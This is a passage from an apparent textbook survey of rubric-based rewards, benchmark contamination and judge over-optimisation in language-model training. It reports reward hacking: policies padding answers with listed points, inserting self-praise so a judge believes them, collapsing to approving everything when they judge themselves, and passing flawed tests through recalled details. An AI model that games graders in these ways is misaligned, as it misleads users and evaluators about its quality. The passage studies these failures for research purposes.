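Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used this format for training. They had about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts, too many for experts to write rubrics for, so they had GPT-4o and o3-mini write the rubrics. The model was given a prompt and its reference answer, wrote a list of criteria that a judge could check one at a time, and labelled each criterion Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall (a mistake to avoid).

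One medical prompt asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65-kilogram patient with severe acidosis. The standard formula gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends about 150, because correcting too quickly is dangerous. The rubric has one Essential criterion for the formula, another for the safe dose, and an Important one for explaining the difference.

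A generated rubric also repeats errors in the prompt. One science prompt is a question about how "immulcifiers", apparently a garbled "emulsifiers", affect solubility. The reference answer is a single sentence about boric acid and doesn't mention them, but the rubric includes a criterion, labelled Important, for explaining what immulcifiers do, so a policy that questioned the word could lose marks.

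Gunjal and colleagues tried two ways of turning the criteria into a reward. The first is a weighted sum:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j} w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j} w_j}$$

Here c<sub>j</sub> is 1 if the judge decides that the answer meets criterion j and 0 otherwise. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, Important 0.7, Optional 0.3 and Pitfall 0.9. Pitfalls are worded so that avoiding the mistake counts as meeting the criterion. In the second method, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer one overall mark from 1 to 10, which the team rescaled to between 0 and 1. A developer can see which criteria produced a weighted sum, while an overall mark lets the judge decide that one omission ruins the answer.

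### Four criteria and two answers

Suppose a user writes, "I'm 58, my chest has felt tight for half an hour and my left arm aches. What should I do?" Answer A tells the user in two sentences to call an ambulance now and not to drive. Answer B is a page about possible causes and risk factors that ends by advising the user not to drive and to see a doctor this week.

| Criterion | Label | Weight | Raised weight | A | B |
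|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says to call an ambulance now | Essential | 1.0 | 3.0 | Met | Not met |
| Says not to drive | Optional | 0.3 | 0.3 | Met | Met |
| Explains possible causes | Important | 0.7 | 0.7 | Not met | Met |
| Covers risk factors such as smoking | Important | 0.7 | 0.7 | Not met | Met |

With the weights that Gunjal and colleagues used, A scores 1.3 / 2.7 = 0.48 and B scores 1.7 / 2.7 = 0.63. If the first weight is raised to 3, A scores 3.3 / 4.7 = 0.70 and B scores 1.7 / 4.7 = 0.36. A scores higher than B whenever the first weight is above 1.4.

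If the policy samples four answers like A and four like B, GRPO gives each of the four higher-scoring answers an advantage of +1 and each of the others −1, however small the difference in scores. With the original weights, training therefore makes the policy less likely to tell this user to call an ambulance.

### What the rubrics added

Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model using GRPO, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In one set of experiments, they took the prompts from HealthBench and held out 1,000 conversations for testing. All the rubric rewards below are overall marks.

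| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Overall mark, no rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Overall mark, judge sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Generated rubric, written without a reference | 32.0% |
| Generated rubric, written from a reference | 35.9% |
| Physicians' own rubric | 34.8% |

Giving the judge either a reference answer or a rubric added about 8 points over asking it for an overall mark alone, and giving it a rubric written from a reference answer added 12. Part of the apparent benefit of rubrics therefore comes from having a good answer to draw criteria from. Criteria written by physicians did no better than generated ones. Removing the pitfall criteria from the generated rubrics made no difference, which the team attributes to the difficulty of anticipating a model's mistakes.

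The judge that supplied the rewards also graded the finished policies, so some of the HealthBench gain may come from the policies learning what that judge scores highly. However, the policies trained on science rubrics also scored up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test, than policies trained on a plain overall score.

### Checklists without a reference answer

A learned verifier is hard to evaluate without an exact check to compare it with. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) therefore trained on prompts with constraints like those in IFEval, which a program can check, but kept the program out of training. DeepSeek-R1 turned each prompt into a checklist, a second model answered yes or no to each item, and the reward was the share of items met. If a prompt asks for three bullet points, a mention of Paris and no use of the word "travel", an answer that meets two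 of these three requirements earns 2/3.

Splitting the judgement into separate items reduces noise. A single yes-or-no verdict has a variance of up to 1/4, while the average of K verdicts with independent errors has a variance of at most 1/(4K). Single items are also easier to judge. GPT-OSS-20B recognised only 48% of fully correct answers when it judged them whole, but 87% of the items that answers had met. It was also slightly better at rejecting failures when it judged items, so J, the difference in expected reward between a correct and an incorrect answer, rose from 0.14 to 0.59. However, with split judgement, an answer that breaks the instructions still earns most of the reward.

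Training with this judge raised the policy's IFEval score from 73.9% to 84.2%. A larger judge raised it to 85.0%, and the exact checker to 88.9%. The choice of checklists also had a large effect on the score. In shorter runs with the 20-billion-parameter judge, the policy scored 75.1% with checklists written by its own starting version, 82.4% with DeepSeek-R1's, and 85.9% with the true constraints.

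The team also let the policy judge its own answers during training. Its IFEval score fell to 55.1%, which fits what the paper calls "always-yes collapse", where the model can get more reward by approving everything than by answering better. When the team also trained it on labelled verdicts, with a penalty for approving failed answers, the score rose to 77.0%, still well below the result with a separate judge. Even the result with a separate judge covers only constraints simple enough for a program to check, and medical criteria are harder to judge.

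### Higher scores and worse answers

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had three frontier models compare a policy's answers to medical questions before and after rubric training. The models preferred the later answers on 86% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the earlier answers on 78% without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.1, while factual correctness fell by 0.9, relevance by 1.1 and conciseness by 2.9.

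The likely reason is that 90% of the weight in these rubrics went to including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Listing what an answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. As training went on, answers became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test rubrics with a different balance, so the evidence for this explanation is correlational.

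That policy had a strong judge, and errors in applying the rubric made the problem worse when the judge was weaker. For criteria on which the policy had just begun to earn credit, the team measured the share of cases in which all three frontier models rejected that credit. With GPT-4o-mini as the medical judge, the share rose from 39% to 65% during training. GPT-4o-mini would accept an answer that met half of a two-part criterion, or one that mentioned the right topic without making the required point. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, which is another reason to treat their HealthBench gains with some caution.

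*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests more directly whether models learn to list points. Before training, the team edited a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the weighted-sum reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. After training on that reward, Qwen3-4B replied to "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters. The reply failed both consensus criteria for that conversation, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in text.

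Across HealthBench, the policy's score on the conversation-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on the consensus criteria, which physicians wrote and training hadn't used, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Language models, not clinicians, graded these answers, as they did the medical answers in the other training experiments here. The same kind of training did improve creative and professional writing.

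### Changing the sum

The same team's later method, ProRubric, keeps the criteria but changes how they are combined. It sorts them into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Suppose the chest-pain rubric keeps its original weights and has one group for the ambulance and driving criteria and another for causes and risk factors. Answer B no longer earns anything for its advice about driving, because it omits the ambulance. It still beats A by 0.52 to 0.48, because credit adds up across groups. ProRubric therefore also gives each group a failure clause. If the second group's clause rules out advice that delays urgent care, B's reward falls to zero.

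| Reward | Specific criteria | Consensus criteria |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Reweighting the criteria didn't help, even though it can reverse the order of two answers. With a long rubric, a policy can perhaps still make up for one missed criterion by meeting several small ones. Shortening answers by 42% barely helped either (the consensus score was 27.1), so length alone isn't the problem. Giving each answer one overall mark, the simpler method that Gunjal and colleagues already preferred, did as well as ProRubric in medicine but not in science. Failure clauses contributed about 2 points, which is within the variation between runs.

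None of these changes recovered even half of the loss on the consensus criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues could therefore still be right that the loss occurs because the rubrics don't mention many of the ways an answer can be bad.

### Changing the rubric

If nobody can list a policy's mistakes in advance, one option is to add criteria as the mistakes appear. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, did this at every training step. For each prompt, o3-mini compared eight answers from the current policy with eight from an earlier version and turned any differences that the rubric didn't cover into new criteria. They wanted to catch exploits such as self-praise, in which a policy writes that its advice is the most relevant and the judge believes it.

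*RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in a rubric before training begins. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) revises each rubric by testing it on synthetic pairs of answers, but the language model that compares them may fail on answers it can't verify, such as complex code. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random part of the rubric at each step so that the policy can't learn a fixed list of criteria. It treats a widening gap between the training judge's scores and those of a stronger judge from another model family as a sign of reward hacking.

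The results from Rezaei and colleagues show how much of the improvement comes from longer answers. On the chat benchmark AlpacaEval, training with fixed, human-written rubrics raised the policy's win rate from 30.0% to 46.4%, but the length-corrected rate went from 28.2% to 28.0%. Adding criteria during training raised the uncorrected rate to 54% or 55%, depending on which earlier version of the policy supplied the comparison answers, and the corrected rate to 31.5% or 30.4%. Adding the same list of general requirements to every human-written rubric instead gave a corrected rate of 30.3%.

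## What does a benchmark score mean after training on similar tasks?

Suppose a model's score on a mathematics benchmark such as MATH-500 rises from 50% to 70% after its developer trains it on mathematics problems. One problem in MATH-500 is to find how many integers n > 1 make 2<sup>24</sup> a perfect nth power. The answer is 7, because 24 has seven divisors greater than 1. The model may now get this problem right for any of four reasons.

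| Source of the gain | What the training data contained | What a reader can conclude from the score |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised test items | This problem and its answer | Almost nothing about other problems |
| Near copies | The same problem reworded, or with 3<sup>20</sup> | The model can handle problems built on this template |
| Practice on the task format | Thousands of other competition problems with one boxed number as the answer | The model will do well on similar tests, but comparing it with an unpractised model is unfair |
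| Broader ability | Anything that taught the model to reason about divisors | The model should also do better when divisors come up in a proof or a program |

Most real gains probably mix several of these, and the score alone can't separate them. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, argue that keeping a test private stops only the direct leak of its items. A private medical quiz written from published case reports is still compromised if the model was trained on the reports. Near copies of test items can be as damaging as the originals. They cite a 13-billion-parameter model that reached GPT-4's level on a benchmark after training on rephrased test items. Filters that look for shared wording miss these rephrased items.

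Angulo and colleagues recommend testing for a learned template by changing names and numbers, adding irrelevant clauses, and reporting scores on both the original and altered versions. They also found that the categories in their coding scheme are hard to apply. When two outside coders used the scheme on 29 documents, their median agreement was 0.21, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

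### Training on the test set itself

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, measured directly how much a model gains from having seen the test items. They trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's training split and another, the "oracle", on the test set, then tested both on the test set. The *Oracle Performance Gap* is the share of the oracle's accuracy that the ordinary copy lacks:

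$$\mathrm{OPG} = \frac{P_{\text{oracle}} - P_{\text{train}}}{P_{\text{oracle}}}$$

If the oracle scores 80% and the ordinary copy scores 60%, the gap is 25% of the oracle's score. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained with GRPO showed almost no gap. DeepScaler contains competition mathematics problems, and HeadQA contains multiple-choice questions from Spanish medical exams.

| Benchmark | Before | Trained on 10% of training split | Trained on full training split | Trained on test set | Gap |
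|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8 | 73.6 | 74.0 | 74.0 | −0.05% |
| GSM8K | 88.4 | 88.8 | 91.7 | 91.9 | 0.16% |
| DeepScaler | 35.7 | 42.1 | 42.4 | 42.6 | 0.66% |
| HeadQA | 52.2 | 72.9 | 75.2 | 75.6 | 0.53% |

The gap was similarly small with another reinforcement learning algorithm, with Llama-3-8B, and on tests of logic and medicine.

Chen and colleagues blame the benchmarks, arguing that the training and test splits are so alike that "unseen" problems no longer test generalisation. The training method is another possible explanation. GRPO can't reinforce a correct answer that the policy never produces, and in these runs the policy made only five attempts at each problem in each of five passes. When the model was instead trained to imitate answers in the training text, the gap on MATH was 35%. But that comparison is weak, because imitation harmed the model. Even the copy trained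 on answers from the MATH test set scored 64.2, below the model's 68.8 before training.

The column for 10% of the training split gives some evidence of what the policy learned. On HeadQA, a tenth of the questions produced 21 of the 23 points gained. The policy is unlikely to have learned much medicine from right-or-wrong feedback on so few questions. It more likely learned the task format, meaning how to approach and answer this kind of question.

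### Harder, stranger and altered problems

A gap of zero is compatible with both narrow practice and broad ability, so Chen and colleagues added three stress tests.

One experiment separated MATH problems into five levels of difficulty and trained a copy of the model on each level. The 7-billion-parameter copies had almost the same average accuracy across all levels, from 78.6% to 80.1%, but differed on the hardest problems. The copy trained on level 5 solved 64% of the level 5 problems, compared with 52% for the copy trained on level 1. However, the level 5 copy had trained on those same problems. In a related experiment with new level 5 problems, the corresponding scores were 52.5% and 50%, a difference of one problem. Training on the test problems themselves may therefore improve scores on hard problems, and an average over all levels can hide this effect.

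For the second test, they trained on 2,000 problems with similar content and tested on five sets of 80 problems that were progressively less similar to the training problems. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 7.25 points on the closest set, 5 on the middle one and 1.25 on the fourth, and lost 2.5 on the farthest. The 3-billion-parameter model's results also declined, from a gain of 2.25 points to a loss of 3.75. A loss of 2.5 points is only two problems, so the steady decline in both models is better evidence than the losses on the farthest set.

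The third test changed a rule of mathematics. In one problem, the model had to add and subtract before multiplying and dividing, and find the value of (3x − 2)/(x − 2) at x = 0. Under the new rule, the numerator is 3 × (0 − 2) = −6 and the denominator is −2, so the answer is 3. The trained model used the ordinary rule and answered 1. Its accuracy fell from 74.8% on standard problems to 41.2% on altered ones. This shows that the model often falls back on familiar rules, but not that reinforcement learning caused the problem, because the comparison didn't include a model without that training.

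### Giving every model the same practice

A developer who knows that a test is multiple-choice can include multiple-choice questions in training without using the test items. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task" and consider it legitimate or at least unavoidable. They compare it to altitude training, which gave some runners an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organisers didn't ban it, and other athletes took it up.

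The paper compares 56 base models, which had finished pretraining but not post-training, on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. To separate the effect of newer training practices from that of more computing power, the team fitted

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

Here A is accuracy, C is the compute used in pretraining, c<sub>e</sub> is the point where scores start to rise above chance, and r is the accuracy of random guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal compute. This advantage was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

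The team then fine-tuned every model on the same task data and tested it again. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests, and for GSM8K, they used about 600,000 mathematics examples. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and θ became small and statistically insignificant on both benchmarks. On GSM8K, models moved by an average of 7.7 places in the ranking, and one moved by 21.

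Memorised test items could also have produced the newer models' original advantage, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag. These are usually scored by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to each full answer, and the newer models had no advantage when scored this way. When the team instead listed the options and asked for a letter, as in MMLU, a large advantage appeared. The advantage on MMLU disappeared when they compared the probabilities of full answers. Each test's questions were the same in both formats, so most of the advantage on MMLU must have come from skill at picking a letter.

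The GSM8K result is harder to interpret. Training on 600,000 mathematics examples teaches a model mathematics as well as a format. If the newer models had already learned more mathematics, training the older ones on the same examples would remove a real difference between them. The adjusted score measures how good a model can become after training on the task, which is useful to someone who will fine-tune it, but someone who will use the model as it is needs the unadjusted score. The adjustment also takes compute, and it fails if a developer trained a model on data that nobody else can obtain.

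A follow-up paper, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025), found that equal preparation also makes different benchmarks agree more closely on which models are best. It recommends making equal preparation a default part of benchmarking.

### New constraints, same kind of check

IFEval tests whether a model obeys checkable instructions, such as a word limit or an answer in JSON. It has about 540 prompts but only 25 kinds of constraint, and many developers generate training data from the same 25. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, built IFBench to test whether models trained this way could follow other kinds of constraint. Its 300 prompts use 58 new kinds, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. In July 2025, models that scored above 80% on IFEval often scored below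 50% on IFBench. Both benchmarks were still in use in August 2026, for example in *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026).

Pyatkin and colleagues attribute the difference to overfitting, but part of it must come from difficulty, since they chose the new constraints to be challenging. Another of their experiments isolates overfitting better because it keeps the constraint the same and changes only the numbers. For instance, models trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences were tested on limits of 1 to 20. Models trained on a different range from the test's consistently scored lower than models trained on the same range, while those trained on a wider range that included the test range did as well or better.

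The team also wrote 29 new training constraints that appear in neither benchmark, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model on these and IFEval's 25.

| Reward | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 (chat quality) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Constraint checks | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Constraint checks and a reward model | 86.1 | 30.0 | 31.6 |

Training with constraint checks alone reduced the model's failures by 59% on IFEval, whose constraints had appeared in training, and by 26% on IFBench. The improvement on IFBench can't come from memorised items or training on the same constraints, so the model learned something more general about following checkable instructions.

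The model trained on similar tasks also learned to neglect the rest of the request. One prompt asked for the best discount at a flower shop, with a minimum length and certain required words, and an over-trained model only repeated the required words. Adding a reward model to the training mostly preserved the quality of chat answers, but the gain on IFBench shrank from 19 points to 4.5. A high IFBench score therefore shows that a model can follow unfamiliar constraints, but a reader needs another test to know whether it still answers the question.

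### Random rewards and a 21-point gain

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) report the hardest result to explain. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on rewards of decreasing quality, including one that marked answers right or wrong at random, and measured the gain on MATH-500.

| What earned the reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| A correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
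| A correct answer, with only one training problem | 26.0 |
| An answer matching an incorrect label | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (random) | 21.4 |
| The required format | 13.8 |

The same rewards often produced no gain in Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models, so Qwen's gain depended on something already present in that model. Researchers disagree about what it was.

Shao and colleagues think that training amplified a useful behavior Qwen2.5-Math already had. The model often writes Python code while working on a problem, though it can't run the code. Answers with code were more often correct, and their share rose from 65% before training to over 90% after training on spurious rewards.

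Random rewards can strengthen a model's existing tendencies because GRPO stops pushing a token's probability once it has changed by more than a set proportion, commonly 20%. For a token with a probability of 0.9, the upper limit is 1.08, which is impossible to reach, so the limit only stops downward pushes, at 0.72. A token with a probability of 0.05 can rise only to 0.06 before the limit applies. Random rewards push probabilities up and down equally often, so the limit lets common tokens gain probability at the expense of rare ones, and the model's most frequent behavior becomes more frequent.

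Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, instead blame contamination. They gave models the first 60% of each test problem and counted how often the models reproduced the rest word for word. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did so for 54.6% of problems and Llama-3.1-8B for 3.8%. Given only the first 40% of the 2^24 problem, a related model, Qwen2.5-7B, completed the question and answered it correctly. On the AIME competition, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 20% of the 2024 problems but none of the 2025 problems, which came out after the model's release.

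Wu and colleagues avoided contamination by generating new arithmetic problems and training on those. Correct rewards steadily improved the model, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and inverted rewards made it worse. The researchers conclude that random rewards had only helped the model recall MATH-500.

The first half of their case is convincing, since Qwen2.5 had clearly seen many MATH-500 problems. The arithmetic experiment is less decisive because its problems are long calculations with awkward fractions, and writing code without running it may not help with those. If so, the habit explanation could predict the same failure.

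Other evidence suggests that recall doesn't fully explain the gains. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a blog post on the same project, reports that a meaningless prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over its default prompt, without any training. Wu and colleagues likewise found that the standard chat format sharply lowered the untrained Qwen model's score, so much of the apparent gain from training only made up for that drop. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue more broadly that several papers on reinforcement learning, including this one, reported starting scores that were too low.

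Later studies haven't settled the dispute:

- *Mirage or Method?* (2025) argues that the deciding factor is how good a model already is at the task. It identifies two sets of puzzles on which models do well without any sign of contamination, so skill and exposure can come apart.
- *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) used training problems that don't appear in Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources, and concludes that random rewards mainly change how varied the model's answers are. Clean training problems don't rule out leaked test problems, though.
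- *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks inside the model and locates layers that seem to switch it from reasoning to recall. But it treats every question that the model got right only after training as leaked, which assumes much of what it sets out to show.
- *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) turned random rewards into a test of what models already contain. In five comparisons with OLMo 2 models, they had no statistically significant effect after correction for the number of tests.

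In *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a lecture that accompanies the textbook, Lambert says that only contamination can explain the Qwen gains. That claim goes further than the evidence supports, and further than *Spurious Rewards*, which Lambert co-wrote.

Under either explanation, a gain on a contaminated benchmark doesn't show that a training method taught reasoning. *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing methods on several model families and using random rewards as a control. If random rewards raise the score by 21 points and correct ones raise it by 29, the correct labels account for about 8 points of the gain.

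*Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open model, reports no gain from this control and interprets that as a sign that test problems had been removed from the training data. The result is reassuring but doesn't prove this, because a model with no useful habit to amplify would also show no gain. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) suggests keeping contaminated benchmarks but labelling them as tests of memorisation, and reporting at least one clean benchmark beside them.

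### How SWE-bench Verified lost its value

Contamination and bad tests can make each other worse, as they did with SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024 after software engineers screened its 500 tasks for faults. By early 2026, leading models had reached 80.9%, up only six points in six months. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each of these tasks, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

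In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the task description, so a correct fix with a different function name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description didn't specify. One task described a single bug, but its tests covered three. Another 5.1% had other faults.

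The audit covered tasks that models often failed, so the fault rate for the whole benchmark is lower than 59.4%. The audit still found faults in about 82 of the 500 tasks. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score 83.6%, close to the best scores at the time. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which had earlier estimated an error rate of 5 to 10%, now marks the benchmark as flawed.

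A model can pass a faulty test if it remembers details that the description leaves out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The test for one required a parameter named `edit_only`, though the description didn't. The model's reasoning included the fact that this parameter was added around version 4.1 of Django, the software used in the task. To look for more cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task. Each model could reproduce the human-written fix or exact details of the description for some tasks.

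Some of this knowledge could have come from outside the benchmark. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced code and a comment that the human fix had deleted, but both had been public in the original project. A model trained on open-source code would have learned such things even if nobody had published SWE-bench.

OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended the public part of SWE-bench Pro instead. The same probing found fewer and milder cases of contamination in that set, and no model reproduced a complete fix. OpenAI also points to GDPval, where professionals write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the results. This approach costs more but avoids both public solutions and brittle tests.

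### Training on the training split on purpose

The training splits of GSM8K and MATH were once among the best mathematics data available. Lambert argues that it is therefore rational for a lab to train on them if it doesn't use those benchmarks to measure its progress. The lab gets a better model and loses only a measurement it wasn't using.

The argument holds inside the lab, but outsiders may still run the benchmark and compare the result with that of a model that was not trained on similar tasks. Disclosure solves much of this problem. The *Tulu 3* team disclosed that it trained on both splits, so a reader knows that its scores on the two tests come from a model trained on similar tasks. Lambert notes that leading labs work to improve about 50 prioritised evaluations, but none discloses which public benchmarks it kept out of that process. Without such a disclosure, a reader should assume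 that the model was trained on tasks similar to those in the benchmark.

A lab can also train on test problems without meaning to. *Tulu 3* reports that several popular open post-training datasets overlapped with benchmarks. UltraFeedback overlapped with TruthfulQA, Evol-CodeAlpaca with the coding test HumanEval, and NuminaMath with MATH. A developer who downloaded NuminaMath to avoid using MATH directly could still have trained on some of MATH's test problems.

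## What happens when the same judge or reward model both trains and tests?

Grading a finished policy with the same scorer that trained it can give a misleading result, even if the developer kept every test question out of training. The policy may have learned to exploit the scorer's mistakes, and the scorer will repeat those mistakes in the test.

Measuring how large this error gets requires knowing the true quality of the answers at every stage of optimisation, which would take an enormous number of human ratings. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by treating a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. When they optimised policies against the proxies, by best-of-N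 or reinforcement learning, the gold score rose at first and later fell.

### The true score peaks while the proxy's keeps rising

Gao and colleagues measured how far optimisation had moved the policy by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-N, it depends only on N:

$$d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}_{\text{best-of-}N} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

Two formulas fitted the gold score R, measured relative to the starting model's:

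$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

Here a stands for the gain from optimisation and b for the loss from over-optimisation. Both depend on the method and the proxy. The team chose the best-of-N formula from results up to N = 1,000, and the formula then predicted results up to N = 60,000.

An invented case has a = 1, b = 0.25 and a proxy score equal to d. (In the experiments, proxy scores eventually grew roughly in proportion to d.) The true reward under best-of-N then peaks at d = a/(2b) = 2 and returns to zero at d = a/b = 4.

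| N | d | True reward | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 | 1.35 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 | 2.43 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 | 3.16 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 | 4.00 |

A test that reuses the proxy would show scores rising all the way down the table, with the highest in the last row, where the answers are no better than the starting model's. The error is small at first, though, and best-of-16 already achieves 90% of the possible gain.

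With the same a and b, the reinforcement learning formula peaks much later, at d = e³ ≈ 20. The real coefficients differ between methods, but reinforcement learning needed far more KL both to improve the policy and to over-optimise it. A KL value that is safe for one method is therefore a poor guide to the other. In these experiments, the KL penalty worked like stopping early and didn't improve the gold score at a given KL, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings.

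Random noise in the proxy can't easily explain the fall in the gold score. If the proxy's score were the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, each extra point of proxy score would add half a point of true reward on average. The true reward would rise more slowly than the proxy's score but never fall, and a developer could correct the test by halving the result. Since it did fall, either the noise isn't normally distributed or optimisation finds answers that the proxy systematically overrates. In either case, scaling the proxy's score by a fixed factor wouldn't correct the test.

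The gold model was also a reward model, so quality as judged by humans might peak earlier or later. Newer experiments have found the same general pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4 win rates as the measure of true quality and found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods like DPO. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. Their own scaling law explains 97 to 99% of the variation.

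### Length, style and a judge's own writing

Testing with a different judge works only if the second judge doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. Some mistakes are very common among language-model judges, which tend to favour longer answers and more agreeable ones. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) cites evidence that both people and preference models prefer convincingly written answers to correct ones.

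*QUBRIC* (2026), a study of rubric-based training, compared three training judges on the same data. The resulting policies performed about equally well, but the Claude Sonnet judge rewarded longer answers, and more outputs from the policy it trained hit the length limit. A Claude Sonnet model also evaluated the policies, so the comparison can't rule out that the evaluator shared this preference for length. In the experiments with DPO-like methods, adding a length correction to the training objective did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

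Judges also tend to prefer their own writing, which researchers call self-preference or egocentric bias. A developer can avoid the simplest form of this bias by not letting a model grade itself, but it is harder to avoid when the model under test has learned to write like the judge.

### Preference leakage

Developers often have a strong model write training answers for a smaller "student" model. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) showed that a judge related to the strong model favours the student. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a student model on each set of answers. They then compared pairs of students on two chat benchmarks, using the models that had written the students' training data as judges.

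Let w<sub>AB</sub> be the win rate of model A's student when model B is the judge. The preference leakage score is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{w_{AA}-\bar w_A}{\bar w_A}+\frac{w_{BB}-\bar w_B}{\bar w_B}\right), \qquad \bar w_A=\frac{w_{AA}+w_{AB}}{2}, \quad \bar w_B=\frac{w_{BB}+w_{BA}}{2}$$

If each judge gives its own student 60% of the wins, each student's average is 50%, and the score is (60 − 50)/50 = 20%. The following scores come from two students trained from Mistral-7B, one taught by GPT-4o and the other by Gemini.

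| Relation of the judge to the model that wrote the training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same company, different series | 2.8% |

A score of 23.6% corresponds to each judge giving its own student about 62% of the wins, enough to reverse a close comparison.

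When Li and colleagues asked the judges to identify their own student models, they did no better than chance, though a small classifier trained for the task could tell the three students apart 82% of the time. Much of the judges' preference came from style and formatting. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Mathematical questions showed the least leakage, probably because a judge's preferences matter less when an answer is either right or wrong.

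The score for the pair GPT-4o and Llama was close to zero with both student models, while every pair that included Gemini had a high score. The score measures only how far two judges differ, so the near-zero result could mean that neither GPT-4o nor Llama favours its student, or that both overrate the same answers.

Most of these students learned by imitating the strong model's text. When the student instead trained with DPO on the strong model's choices between the student's own answers, the score fell to 5.2%. This is closer to how a judge supplies rewards, but a long reinforcement learning run optimizes the student against the judge far more than one round of DPO does, so the lower score may not hold there.

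### Judges that accept empty answers

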